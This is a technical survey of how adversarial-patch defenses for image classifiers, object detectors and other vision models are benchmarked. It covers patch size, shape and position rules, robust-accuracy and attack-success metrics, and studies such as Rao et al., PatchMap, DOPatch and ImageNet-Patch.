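# Benchmark protocols for testing patch defenses on unseen sizes, shapes and locations

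## What a patch-defense test has to specify

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker may set freely to make a vision model err. Older attacks alter every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, whereas a patch is plainly visible, and an attacker can print it and stick it on something. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known demonstration. An image classifier (a model that gives a whole image one label) labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers laid a printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) fooled a classifier with a patch covering only about 2% of the picture, a square of 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image, placed near a corner to keep clear of the main object.

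Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find, have the same weakness. *DPatch* (2018) describes an early attack on them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts such attacks by goal. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, such as a person with a patch on the chest. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there.

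Developers defend against patches in three main ways. In adversarial training, they attack the model during training and train it on the attacked images. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) does this for classifiers, with half of each training batch clean and half attacked, and *PBCAT* (2025) does it for detectors. Other defenses locate the suspicious region and blank, smooth or repaint it before the image reaches the model. A certified defense has a proof that no patch within a declared threat set can change its output, as *PatchCleanser* (2021) offers for image classifiers.

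Without such a proof, the evidence for a defense is its score on the patches used to test it. The score can be high because the defense works, or because the test patches resemble the ones its developers designed it for. To tell which, a reader needs to know exactly which patches the test used.

### Mask and pattern

Most of the literature writes a patched image x′ in the same way:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

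Here x is the original image, m is a mask of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the image, δ holds the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patched image shows δ where m is 1 and x where m is 0. Karmon and colleagues introduced the mask so that the patch would replace pixels rather than add noise to them. Rao and colleagues use the same formula. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) also uses it but writes the mask as μ.

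In the formula, the mask m sets the size, shape, position and number of patches, and the pattern δ sets their appearance. Moving a patch changes only m, apart from shifting δ to the new position, while rotating or enlarging a patch changes m and also resamples δ. The threat grid of a test is the set of combinations of size, shape, position rule and number of patches on which a researcher tests a defense, and each combination is one cell.

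The test also has to specify some limits on δ. Karmon and colleagues made some patches whose values could go outside the range of a real image and others whose values stayed inside it. When placed in the bottom right corner of 100 test images, the out-of-range patches removed the original label every time, and the in-range patches did so in 78.9% of attempts.

A patch can also be image-specific, meaning optimized on one image, or universal, meaning optimized to work on many. Image-specific patches can be very brittle. When Karmon and colleagues shifted one of theirs by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the original label with high confidence. To make universal patches, they drew a new random image and location at every optimization step. The resulting out-of-range patches suppressed the original label at an average of 97% of the positions in a test image. Brown and colleagues had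 earlier used a similar method, maximizing the expected log-probability of the target class over random images, locations, rotations and scales.

A universal patch transfers better across images but is usually a weaker attack on any given image. On CIFAR10, a set of 32×32 photographs, the most robust classifier that Rao and colleagues trained misclassified 9.1% of images under universal patches for one target class, and 45.1% when the attack fitted pattern and position to each image. The gap may also reflect the choice of position, since the universal patches kept one position across all images while the other attack searched for one. Reporting only the 9.1% would still make this model look much more robust than reporting only the 45.1%.

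### Robust accuracy over one mask and over many

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that a classifier still labels correctly. Take N test images, and let cᵢ(m) be 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly with the patch at mask m, and 0 if it does not. For a single mask,

R(m) = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ(m).

Most tests involve a family M of masks, for instance one square at every position in the image. One can average over the family,

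R_avg(M) = (1/N) Σᵢ [mean of cᵢ(m) over m in M],

or take the worst case for each image separately,

R_worst(M) = (1/N) Σᵢ [minimum of cᵢ(m) over m in M].

In the worst-case form an image counts as correct only if no mask in the family produces an error on it.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a patch in the top left corner fools a classifier on 5 of 100 images, one in the top right on 5 others, one in the bottom left on another 5, and one in the bottom right on 25, with no overlap between the four groups. Then R(m) for the top left corner is 95%, R_avg is 90% and R_worst is 60%. If the 15 images in the three small groups were instead among the 25, the average would still be 90%, but the worst case would rise to 75%. So readers can't calculate the worst case from a published average, or even from a full table of results for each mask, without knowing which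 images failed at which positions.

A test can use the average if the patch lands in a random place, or the worst case if an attacker can choose the place for each image. Pintor and colleagues average over random rotations and shifts. Rao and colleagues report the worst case for each image over 33 restarts of their attack, where both the pattern and the position can differ between restarts. Those restarts don't cover every possibility, so the true worst case may be lower than the figure they report.

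What goes into the family also matters. A worst case over positions at one size is informative, but one over all sizes at once will mostly reflect the largest patches and hide how the defense did on smaller ones.

Researchers usually measure attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An ASR is hard to interpret unless the researcher states both the goal and the denominator. Karmon and colleagues scored the same attack at 79% when success meant the target label with at least 90% confidence, at 91% when the target label only had to rank first, and at 98% when any wrong label counted. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) avoids this confusion by reporting ASR and target-class success in separate columns. The denominator matters because the model misclassifies some images before any attack, and a study may or may not exclude them.

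Researchers who test detectors mostly report average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 (AP@0.5). The evaluator ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and counts a box as correct when its overlap with a true box (the area the two share divided by the area they cover together) is at least 0.5. Going down the ranking, the evaluator tracks precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. AP@0.5 is the area under the precision-recall curve. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses AP@0.5 for simulated attacks and attack success rate (ASR) for photographed ones. For ASR, an attack on an image succeeds if the detector returns no person box with both confidence and overlap above 0.5. The two measures can give very different results. If a patch lowered the confidence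 of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.4 and created no false boxes, ASR would be 100% but AP@0.5 would not change, provided the evaluation kept low-confidence boxes.

Either measure also needs an occlusion control, a non-adversarial patch with the same mask, to show how much damage comes from covering pixels. Zhang and colleagues dressed simulated people in random textures as well as adversarial ones. With random textures, an undefended Faster R-CNN detector had an AP@0.5 of 88.52%. Adding Segment and Complete, a defense that finds and removes patches, lowered this to 48.46%. With the adversarial texture, the defended detector's AP@0.5 was 0.43%, so much of the drop from 88.52% had already occurred without adversarial optimization.

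### Four things that can be unseen

A held-out threat is a cell of the grid, or a kind of attack, that the developer did not use to train or tune the defense. A test patch can be new in four ways, but papers often call a patch "unseen" without specifying which.

The mask can be new: a larger patch, a circle after training on squares, a different corner, two patches in place of one.

A test can change the patch's pattern while keeping the same mask. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained detectors to flag patched images, using the ten ready-made square patches of ImageNet-Patch, which are all the same size. One detector, a simple classifier using features from the VGG16 network, was right on 97% to 99% of COCO photographs when the test and training images carried the same patch. When they trained it on one patch and tested it on the other nine, accuracy averaged between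 59% and 80%, depending on the training patch. Size and shape had not changed, so the new patterns probably caused the drop. Kumar and Agarwal warn that scores on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

A test can use a new attack method, meaning a new procedure for producing the patterns. Two patches from one method may differ in every pixel and still share a texture that a defense can detect. Zheng and colleagues therefore excluded two methods entirely from the data they used to retrain several defenses.

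Finally, the attacker may have optimized the patch for another model. Brown and colleagues optimized a patch on four classifiers and then tried it on a fifth. This is a transfer test, in which nobody re-optimizes the patch against the model under test. Unlike the other cases, this one usually puts the attacker at a disadvantage. A patch tends to be weaker against models it wasn't made for, so a defense can do well on "unseen models" without being able to handle anything unfamiliar. Pintor and colleagues accept this limit for their own patches and describe the resulting evaluation as approximate.

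Tests often change several of these at once. The adversarial clothes of Zhang and colleagues cover much more of the body than the usual patch, have a different outline and come from a different attack method. They reduced Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 to below 6% with each of nine defenses, but because all three properties changed together, it is unclear which change caused the drop.

### Size, between and beyond

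If a developer trains a defense on square patches 30 and 60 pixels wide, a test at 45 pixels is interpolation because 45 lies between the trained sizes, while tests at 15 and 80 pixels are extrapolation. Success at 45 pixels is weak evidence of success at 80. Shapes have no such order unless the tester varies a single quantity, such as the ratio of height to width, so a test on a held-out shape is usually neither interpolation nor extrapolation.

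Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment on patch size. They set the edge of a square patch to 0.2 of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, the baseline from earlier work, and then enlarged it to as much as 1.5 times that size. The defense was Feature Norm Clipping, which caps unusually strong responses inside the network and has no setting for patch size. At the baseline size, the defended Faster R-CNN kept an AP@0.5 above 53% against every patch they tried, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector. At 1.5 times that size, the defense no longer helped against patches optimized against it. Against patches optimized on the undefended detector, the defended detector's AP@0.5 stayed above 60% at every size tested. A test that enlarged the patches without optimizing them against the defense would therefore have missed the failure. The experiment covers one defense on one detector,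 and its larger patches go beyond the usual test size, not beyond any training data.

Researchers usually compare patch sizes across studies by area fraction, patch pixels divided by image pixels, but this doesn't measure how much of the object a patch covers or how many values the attacker can choose. The 50×50 patches of Pintor and colleagues cover 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image, or 4.98%. The 8×8 patches of Rao and colleagues cover 64 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image, or 6.25%, which makes them the bigger threat by area fraction. If the object fills 100×100 pixels in the large image and 24×24 in the small one, a patch that lies wholly on the object covers 25% of it in the large image and 11% in the small one. A patch beside the object covers none of it in either image. With three color channels, the attacker can choose 7,500 values in the 50×50 patch and 192 in the 8×8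 patch.

Scaling the patch to the object only partly controls how much of the object's box it covers. Under the baseline rule of Zhang and colleagues, a patch covers 8% of a square box and about 13% of a box three times as tall as it is wide. A patch with edges 1.5 times as long covers 30% of the taller box.

### The choices in every protocol

Every protocol settles the following points, whether or not its authors write them down.

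- Sizes: the patch and image dimensions in pixels, the area fraction of the image and of the attacked object, and the sizes that the defense met in training.
- Shapes: Rao and colleagues and Pintor and colleagues use squares only, while the dataset of Zheng and colleagues also has circles, rectangles and irregular outlines.
- Position rule: fixed, random or searched, with any forbidden zone. Rao and colleagues keep the central 10×10 pixels free. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, placement guided by a map of the regions that matter most to the classifier beats both central and random placement.
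- Number: how many patches appear at once, and whether they share one area budget. Two patches of full size double the covered area, so the count is then not the only thing that changes.
- Attack budget: the optimization steps and restarts. One classifier of Rao and colleagues, which they trained on randomly placed patches, had a robust accuracy of 81.9% against 100 steps and 42.8% against 1,000, with three restarts in both cases.
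- Re-optimization: whether the tester makes new patches for each cell and each defense. An adaptive attack, which the attacker optimizes with full knowledge of the defense, can reverse a result. In simulation, an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN kept an AP@0.5 of 62.65% against clothes that Zhang and colleagues had optimized on the undefended detector, and 5.97% against clothes they had optimized on the defended one.
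- Metric: which form of robust accuracy, or which goal and denominator for ASR, or AP at which overlap, together with the score on clean images and on the occlusion control.

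## Fixed, random and searched patch positions

A classifier that withstands a patch in one place may fail when the patch moves. In 2020, Rao and colleagues measured this by training a separate classifier under each of four position rules and then attacking every classifier under all four. They used CIFAR10 and GTSRB, a German benchmark of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. Later researchers have moved one unchanged patch across whole images, or modelled where a patch does the most harm.

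### Four position rules

Rao and colleagues' attacks all start from a random pattern in a square patch. At each step, the attack computes the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. It then changes every value in the patch by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacks differ in how they set the patch's position.

- Fixed: the patch stays at the same spot near the top left corner, three pixels in from each edge, on every image.
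- Random: the attack draws a position for each image and keeps it until the next restart.
- One-direction search: the attack starts at a random position. After each change to the pattern it picks up, down, left or right at random, tries moving the patch two pixels that way, and keeps the move only if the loss rises.
- Four-direction search: the attack tries all four moves and makes the one that raises the loss most. If none raises it, the patch stays put.

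Each trial move requires one extra run of the classifier, so by the researchers' count the two searches need about two and five times as many runs, respectively, as an attack that leaves the patch in place. Both searches are local and look only two pixels away, so they can settle on a position that is more harmful than its neighbors but less harmful than one farther away. Restarts from new positions partly make up for this. The published algorithm also compares the loss after a move with the loss before the latest change to the pattern, so it can accept a move when only the better pattern raised the loss.

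Rao and colleagues don't let patches overlap the central 10×10 pixels, because they assume that the features that decide the label lie there. They found that without this ban, accuracy dropped significantly because patches hid the object. The ban leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions for an 8×8 patch in a 32×32 image. The study's "worst case" therefore covers only positions near the border, and not an attacker who can stick a patch on the middle of a traffic sign.

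### Training under one rule, testing under another

Each training attack ran for 25 steps from a single start. The test attacks were far stronger, with 30 restarts of 100 steps and three restarts of 1,000 steps. The tables give robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, on 1,000 CIFAR10 images and 1,273 GTSRB images. An image counts as an error if any of the 33 restarts succeeded or if the classifier was already wrong without a patch. The "random pixels" classifier was trained on randomly placed patches of random values instead of attacks.

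Robust error on CIFAR10 (%):

| Training | No patch | Fixed | Random | One-direction | Four-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random pixels | 9.1 | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Fixed | 10.1 | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Random | 9.1 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| One-direction | 8.7 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| Four-direction | 8.8 | 27.9 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

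Robust error on GTSRB (%):

| Training | No patch | Fixed | Random | One-direction | Four-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Random pixels | 2.0 | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Fixed | 2.1 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Random | 2.1 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| One-direction | 2.4 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Four-direction | 2.7 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

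The fixed-position classifier fails most clearly on GTSRB. With the patch where it was in training, the error is 3.0%, barely above the error without a patch. Random placement raises it to 85.6%, and the two searches raise it to 92.3% and 93.9%. A developer who tested only at the training position would have reported 97% robust accuracy. Even the random-pixels classifier, which was never trained on adversarial patterns, did better when the patch moved, and Rao and colleagues suggest that location may matter more than content here. The fixed-position test was easy on this dataset, since the ordinary classifier got only 12.5% wrong, perhaps because that corner of a sign photograph is mostly background. On CIFAR10, the fixed-position classifier already had an error of 63.4% at its training position, so the rise to 82.1% with random placement and to 85.5% and 85.1% with the two searches is smaller.

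Training at random positions transferred much better to other patch positions than training at a fixed one. Against the fixed patch, the random-position classifier had an error of 51.0% on CIFAR10, lower than the classifier trained at that position, and the two had similar errors on GTSRB (3.4% and 3.0%). Searching for the patch position raised the random-position classifier's error from 60.9% to 61.5% and 63.3% on CIFAR10, and from 11.3% to 15.6% and 16.4% on GTSRB.

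The small increase on CIFAR10 is partly due to the scoring. With 33 restarts, the "random" attack tries up to 33 positions on each image and keeps the worst result, so it is already a crude search. When Rao and colleagues cut every attack to 50 steps and three restarts, the same classifier's error was 16.8% at random positions and about 26% under either search.

On CIFAR10, the one-direction classifier had lower error than the random-position classifier under the easier fixed (40.4%) and random (54.2%) placements, but only slightly lower error under four-direction search (62.8% compared with 63.3%). On GTSRB, it had lower error under both random placement (7.6%) and four-direction search (10.4%). The four-direction classifier's CIFAR10 errors under the three placement rules it didn't train on were 27.9%, 39.6% and 44.2%, all below its 45.1% error under the rule it did train on. Its GTSRB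 errors of 3.3%, 7.4% and 10.6% are indistinguishable from the one-direction classifier's. Differences of a point or two in any of these results mean little, because the sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points at these error rates and each row comes from a single trained classifier.

The comparison between rows is confounded because classifiers trained on searched positions also used more computation for their training attacks. Rao and colleagues repeated the training with 50 classifier runs for every attack, which allowed 50 pattern steps at a random position but only 10 with four-direction search. On CIFAR10, the random-position classifier then had an error of 35.7% against four-direction search, compared with 62.8% for one-direction training and 56.5% for four-direction training. This was also lower than the 45.1% error of the best classifier in the main comparison. On GTSRB,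 one-direction training still had the lowest error, at 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random positions and 23.2% for four-direction training. These results therefore don't settle whether to use computation during training to search for positions or to optimize patterns. The fixed-position classifier still performed poorly with equal computation, with errors of 76.9% on CIFAR10 and 91.6% on GTSRB.

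The sparse Fourier transform, a defense that involves no training on patches, showed the same dependence on position. It filters an image before classification to remove the adversarial signal. On GTSRB, its block-by-block version had an error of 11.8% at the fixed position and 74.6% at random ones. The error at the fixed position was only slightly lower than the 12.5% of the ordinary classifier with no defense.

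Rao and colleagues tested every defended classifier only with 8×8 patches, the size used in training. They varied the size in one experiment, on the undefended classifier, and chose 8×8 because error on CIFAR10 levelled off there. On GTSRB the error dipped slightly at 11×11, which they attribute to the larger patch having less room to move. The ban on the center leaves an 11×11 patch only 84 positions. The study therefore provides evidence about unseen positions for one size and one shape, but not about how the defended classifiers would handle a larger patch.

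### Attack steps and restarts

The cut from 33 restarts to three had a large effect, and Rao and colleagues looked at it separately. They attacked four CIFAR10 classifiers at random positions and varied first the number of steps, then the number of restarts. Robust error (%):

| Training | 10 steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 steps, 30 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
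| Random pixels | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Fixed | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Random | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

All columns but the last use three restarts.

In the bottom row, the error of the random-position classifier rises only from 16.4% to 18.1% between 10 and 100 steps. A careful tester could take that for convergence and stop, but the error reaches 57.2% at 1,000 steps. Going from 3 to 30 restarts at 100 steps raises the error from 18.1% to 33.0%.

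Three restarts of 1,000 steps and 30 restarts of 100 steps both total 3,000 steps per image, yet they find different weaknesses. The long runs are far more effective against the random-position classifier (57.2% compared with 33.0%), but the two are close against the fixed-position classifier (73.9% and 71.2%). A plausible reason is that each restart draws a new position, which helps most against a classifier with weak spots away from its training corner. Rao and colleagues sensibly pooled both kinds of run in their main tables.

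Attack effort can affect the measured error more than patch position does. With the patch at the training position on CIFAR10, the fixed-position classifier's error was 12.7% under the attack with 50 steps and three restarts and 63.4% under the full attack, a difference of 51 points. Moving the patch to random positions under the full attack raised the error by another 19 points. A comparison between positions is fair only if the attack has the same budget at each one, and a small budget can make the classifier look robust at all of them.

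### One patch at every position: PatchMap

Rao and colleagues let the pattern and the position change together, while PatchMap, a benchmark from August 2025, keeps the pattern fixed and moves it across the image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) pastes ready-made universal patches from ImageNet-Patch onto 224×224-pixel photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. The patch moves in steps of two pixels, which gives a 112×112 grid of 12,544 positions. The researchers use the original 50×50 patches and copies shrunk to 25×25 and 10×10, without re-optimizing or rotating them. For each placement, they record the label and confidence from an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used classifier.

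The sweep was smaller than the preprint claims. The preprint describes testing all 50,000 validation images with ten patches, which would need about 19 billion placements, but reports between 110 and 150 million classifier runs. The December 2025 journal version repeats the description but adds a table with the first release's grid: 2,000 images, two patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions, or 150.5 million placements. Excluding positions where a patch would extend beyond the frame leaves about 118 million, so only the smaller grid fits the reported numbers.

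An attack succeeds if it changes the predicted label, and the success rate is calculated over the images that the classifier labels correctly without a patch. The table compares three ways of choosing the patch position on ResNet-50. "Guided" is a shortcut that Kimhi and colleagues propose. A separate segmentation model labels each pixel by the kind of object it belongs to, and the patch goes where it covers the most object pixels. "Best" counts an image as fooled if the attack succeeds at any position on the grid.

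| Patch and size | Random (%) | Guided (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50×50 | 39 | 46 | 84 |
| Plate, 25×25 | 19 | 21 | 79 |
| Plate, 10×10 | – | – | 69 |
| Guitar, 50×50 | 32 | 36 | 94 |
| Guitar, 25×25 | 19 | 22 | 82 |
| Guitar, 10×10 | – | – | 71 |

When the 25×25 "plate" patch is tested at one random position per image, 19% of images are vulnerable, compared with 79% in the full sweep. The choice of measure also changes which patch looks more dangerous. At 50×50, "plate" is more effective at random positions, but "guitar" is more effective when each patch is placed at its best positions. Kimhi and colleagues also count the images that a patch fools at more than a given share of positions. "Guitar" fools more images when that share is below roughly 40%, and "plate" does when it is higher.

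Patch size mattered less than one might expect when the attacker could choose the patch's position. A 10×10 patch still succeeded on about 70% of images in at least one position. The paper gives the patch's area as "barely 2%" of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%, which makes the result more striking than the paper suggests. No patch in the sweep was larger than the original 50×50, so the results don't cover larger patches.

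The guided rule closes little of the gap between random and best placement. The abstract reports gains of 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement, but the averages in the journal version's results table show gains over random placement of 2.4 to 5.8 points, depending on patch and size. The most vulnerable spots tend to lie on distinctive parts of an object, such as a dog's head, and much of the rest of the object isn't especially vulnerable. A segmentation model locates the dog but doesn't identify its most vulnerable parts.

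I would not lean on the exact "best" figures, for three reasons.

 

Kimhi and colleagues chose these two patches because they had the highest best-position success in a pilot on 50 images, where the other eight patches ranged from 76% to 83%. The journal version gives 84% and 94% for both the pilot and the main dataset, so it is unclear which sample they come from. With 12,544 attempts per image, a plain gray square would also change some labels, but the sweep has no occlusion control to measure how many.

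The two-pixel spacing is better supported. In the pilot, a one-pixel grid gave identical results, which the researchers attribute to ResNet-50's first layer moving in steps of two pixels. The two spacings may give different results for other networks, or for image-specific patches like the one from Karmon and colleagues that stopped working after a one-pixel shift.

A journal reviewer objected that the benchmark had no other shapes, no rotations and only weak placement rules as baselines. In their published reply, Kimhi and colleagues accepted the lack of rotations and physical effects as limitations, but argued that a method without optimization should not be compared with methods that optimize. They said the guided rule adds about 40% to running time, while iterative position searches add 1,000% or more.

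The larger gap for defenses is that PatchMap includes no patch defense. The closest is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on small changes across the whole image, which Kimhi and colleagues tested only with random, fixed and guided placement. At 50×50, the "plate" patch fooled it on 36% of images at random positions and 39% at guided ones. The released maps record how one undefended classifier responds, so a developer would have to rerun the sweep on the defended model.

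### Harmful positions across models: DOPatch

If harmful positions were the same for every model, a tester could find them once and reuse them. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, examined whether they are the same in face recognition. They used a fixed pattern, usually a cartoon sticker, and tried every position on 100 face photographs except over the facial features. For each face, they estimated where the successful positions were densest for classifiers trained in four different ways. The successful positions clustered in a few regions, which partly overlapped between models on all 100 faces. The evidence that these regions are similar across models is mainly visual, from plotted densities, without a single measure of overlap.

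Their method, DOPatch, uses the clusters. A neural network takes in a face and outputs a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions over horizontal position, vertical position and rotation. The researchers train it so that stickers placed at positions drawn from the mixture fool a known model. They also reward spread, so the mixture doesn't collapse onto a single point. An attacker can then start from this mixture when targeting an unfamiliar model.

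In their attacks, positions from one model were a useful starting point for a search on another, but a poor substitute for that search. They fitted the mixtures on the FaceNet model. Placing the sticker at the mixture's average position, with no further search, fooled FaceNet on 72.6% of faces but ArcFace, another model, on only 12.7%. When the attack could query ArcFace and adjust the mixture, success rose to 53.2%. The same change raised success on CosFace from 17.5% to 65.5%.

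The patterns in these attacks weren't optimized against the models. Wei and colleagues tried four, including random noise, and each fooled FaceNet on more than 70% of faces once the attack had searched for a position. On ImageNet, the attack cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68.8% to 27.5%. A searched position can cause many errors without an adversarial pattern, which is a good reason for PatchMap to have an occlusion control.

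Much as Rao and colleagues had, Wei and colleagues trained models on patches placed in different ways and tested each model against different placement methods. Training FaceNet on randomly placed stickers lowered the success of their single-position search from 84.3% to 59.4%, and training on positions drawn from the DOPatch mixtures lowered it to 1.6%. RHDE, an older position search not used in training, fooled the model trained on random positions on 21.2% of faces and the model trained on DOPatch positions on 4.5%. DOPatch training had a smaller advantage on ArcFace, where random placement alone reduced the success of the strongest attack from 53.2% to 2.2%.

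### Position tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent attack papers mostly confirm that placement matters. *Seeing Isn't Believing* found this for traffic-sign classifiers. *OmniPatch* (2026) found that, against models that label every pixel of an image, a patch on sensitive regions worked better than one placed centrally or at random.

The size of the effect is clearest in robotics. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) compared three spots on a tabletop with a position tied to an object, keeping the patch's pattern and physical size the same. It used 400 trials for each patch, placement and robot-control model. One model, FastWAM, completed 76% to 85% of its tasks with the patch at the tabletop spots and 35% at the object position. The object position was the most harmful for all five models tested.

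That comparison doesn't show that the tabletop spots are safe, because the patches were not re-optimized for them. On the same FastWAM model, *TAPDreamer* (2026) optimized a patch at the upper left corner and copied it unchanged to other positions, then optimized a new patch at each of those positions. The copies did not transfer, but the new patches were effective. Testing only the copies would have wrongly suggested that the model was vulnerable only in that corner.

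*InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that describe infrared images, separates position from pattern in a different way. Before making any patch, the researchers slide a plain gray square along the edge of the image to find where it does the most harm, then use that position for all four attacks they compare. This makes the comparison between patterns fair, although the position may not be the most harmful one for any of the four attacks.

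Tests of defenses can still cover only a few patch positions. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defense against several patches at once, varies their number from one to four and their size from 1% to 4% of the image, but always puts them in the corners. The paper's reasons are that attackers may avoid conspicuous regions and that flaws in medical images often appear near the edge. These are reasons to include corners, but they don't justify testing only there. The 2020 GTSRB results show that a result at one position near a corner can be a poor guide to the rest of the image.

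### What a sample, a grid and a search estimate

Take an image that the classifier labels correctly without a patch, and let pᵢ be the share of allowed positions at which a given patch fools the classifier on image i. Placing the patch at one random position per image estimates the average of pᵢ, the average-case failure rate. If the tester tries k random positions and counts the image as a failure when any of them works, the expected failure rate is

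(1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Attack success with k random restarts lies between the average case and the worst case, and it depends on k. If 1% of positions are harmful for an image (pᵢ = 1%), one draw finds a harmful position 1% of the time and 33 draws find one 28% of the time. Two papers that both report robustness to "random positions" can therefore measure quite different things if only one uses restarts.

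A dense grid measures pᵢ up to the spacing of the grid, so it gives the average, the worst case and the values between them. In the PatchMap results for the 25×25 "plate" patch, the average of pᵢ is about 19%, and pᵢ is above zero for 79% of images. So at least 60% of images are vulnerable at some positions and safe at others.

A search can prove that a harmful position exists, but it may fail only because it stopped too early, as the jump between 100 and 1,000 steps showed. It usually doesn't find the true worst case, and it doesn't measure the average.

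The grid can miss harmful positions because pᵢ refers to one fixed pattern. The *TAPDreamer* result shows that a position can be harmless for a copied patch and harmful for a patch made for that position. A tester could in principle re-optimize the patch at every position, but this would take a lot of computation. For the 336 positions that Rao and colleagues allow, 3,000 steps at each would come to about a million steps per image and a billion for their 1,000 test images. PatchMap needs no optimization and at most 12,544 runs of the classifier per image, patch and size. Without the proofs that certified defenses offer, researchers have to choose between testing a few patterns at every position and testing patterns made for each of a few positions.

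## ImageNet-Patch: pre-made patches for image classifiers

Pintor and colleagues optimized ten patches, pasted them at random positions into ordinary photographs and published the images as a dataset, ImageNet-Patch. A developer can test a classifier by running it on these images and counting the errors, without optimizing any patches. The researchers wanted to save computation and to spare developers the careful tuning that patch attacks need, because a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

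### From 20 photographs to 50,000

All the photographs come from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. Pintor and colleagues set aside 5,000 for testing, the same ones used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. They optimized each patch on 20 of the remaining images, each from a different class and none from the patch's target class. The ten target labels are soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular telephone.

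The optimization of one patch goes as follows.

1. Fill a 50×50 square with random values.
2. For each of the 20 images, draw a random rotation of up to 22.5° (π/8) either way and a random shift of up to 68 pixels from the center along each axis. Paste the patch there.
3. Run each patched image through three ordinary classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. For each one, calculate how the loss on the target label depends on the patch's pixel values.
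4. Average these 60 gradients and change the patch by one step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the patch has had 5,000 updates.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the pattern δ that minimizes

E_A [ Σₖ Σⱼ L(xⱼ ⊕ Aδ, t; θₖ) ].

Here xⱼ is one of the 20 images, t is the target label, and θₖ are the parameters of classifier k. A is a random rotation and shift, ⊕ pastes the patch with the mask formula given earlier, and E_A is the average over the rotations and shifts A can take. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives the target label a high probability.

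Pintor and colleagues summed the loss over k in the hope that the patches would transfer to other models. A pattern that fools only SqueezeNet leaves a high loss on the other two classifiers, so the optimization favors patterns that work on all three. They took this idea from Brown and colleagues but kept the patch's size fixed, whereas Brown and colleagues had also varied its scale.

Finally, they pasted each of the ten patches into all 5,000 test images, again with random rotations and shifts, which gave 50,000 samples. The May 2022 release contains the patched images, sorted into one folder per target label, so everyone who downloads it tests on the same pixels.

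### Which masks the dataset covers

ImageNet-Patch has one patch size, one shape and one patch per image. The share of positions that it covers follows from the 68-pixel limit. Along each axis, an unrotated 50-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel image at 224 − 50 + 1 = 175 positions. Shifts from −68 to +68 pixels allow 137 of them. The covered share is

(137 / 175)² = 18,769 / 30,625 ≈ 61%.

The other 39% lie around the edge. At the largest shift, an unrotated patch is still 19 pixels from the border. A patch turned by 22.5° spans about 65 pixels instead of 50, so its corners can come within about 11 pixels of the border. Pintor and colleagues call the limit a heuristic and say they wanted to avoid patches too close to the image boundary.

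This is nearly the opposite of the test by Rao and colleagues, who did not allow patches in the center. The dataset also leaves out the corner patches used to test *Filtered-ViT*. A defense could fail on every patch at the edge without lowering its score on ImageNet-Patch.

The rotations add limited variety to the mask. A square has the same outline after a quarter turn, so its possible outlines span 90° of rotation, and the dataset covers 45° of that. It contains no squares standing on a corner, circles or long rectangles.

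The fixed size is the more serious gap. ImageNet-Patch has only 50×50 patches, so it can't be used to test whether a defense gets weaker as patches grow or shrink. Pintor and colleagues explain that a patch on a traffic sign has to keep working as a car approaches and the sign grows in the camera's view. At least five of the 12 earlier attacks they compare optimized the patch for changes of scale.

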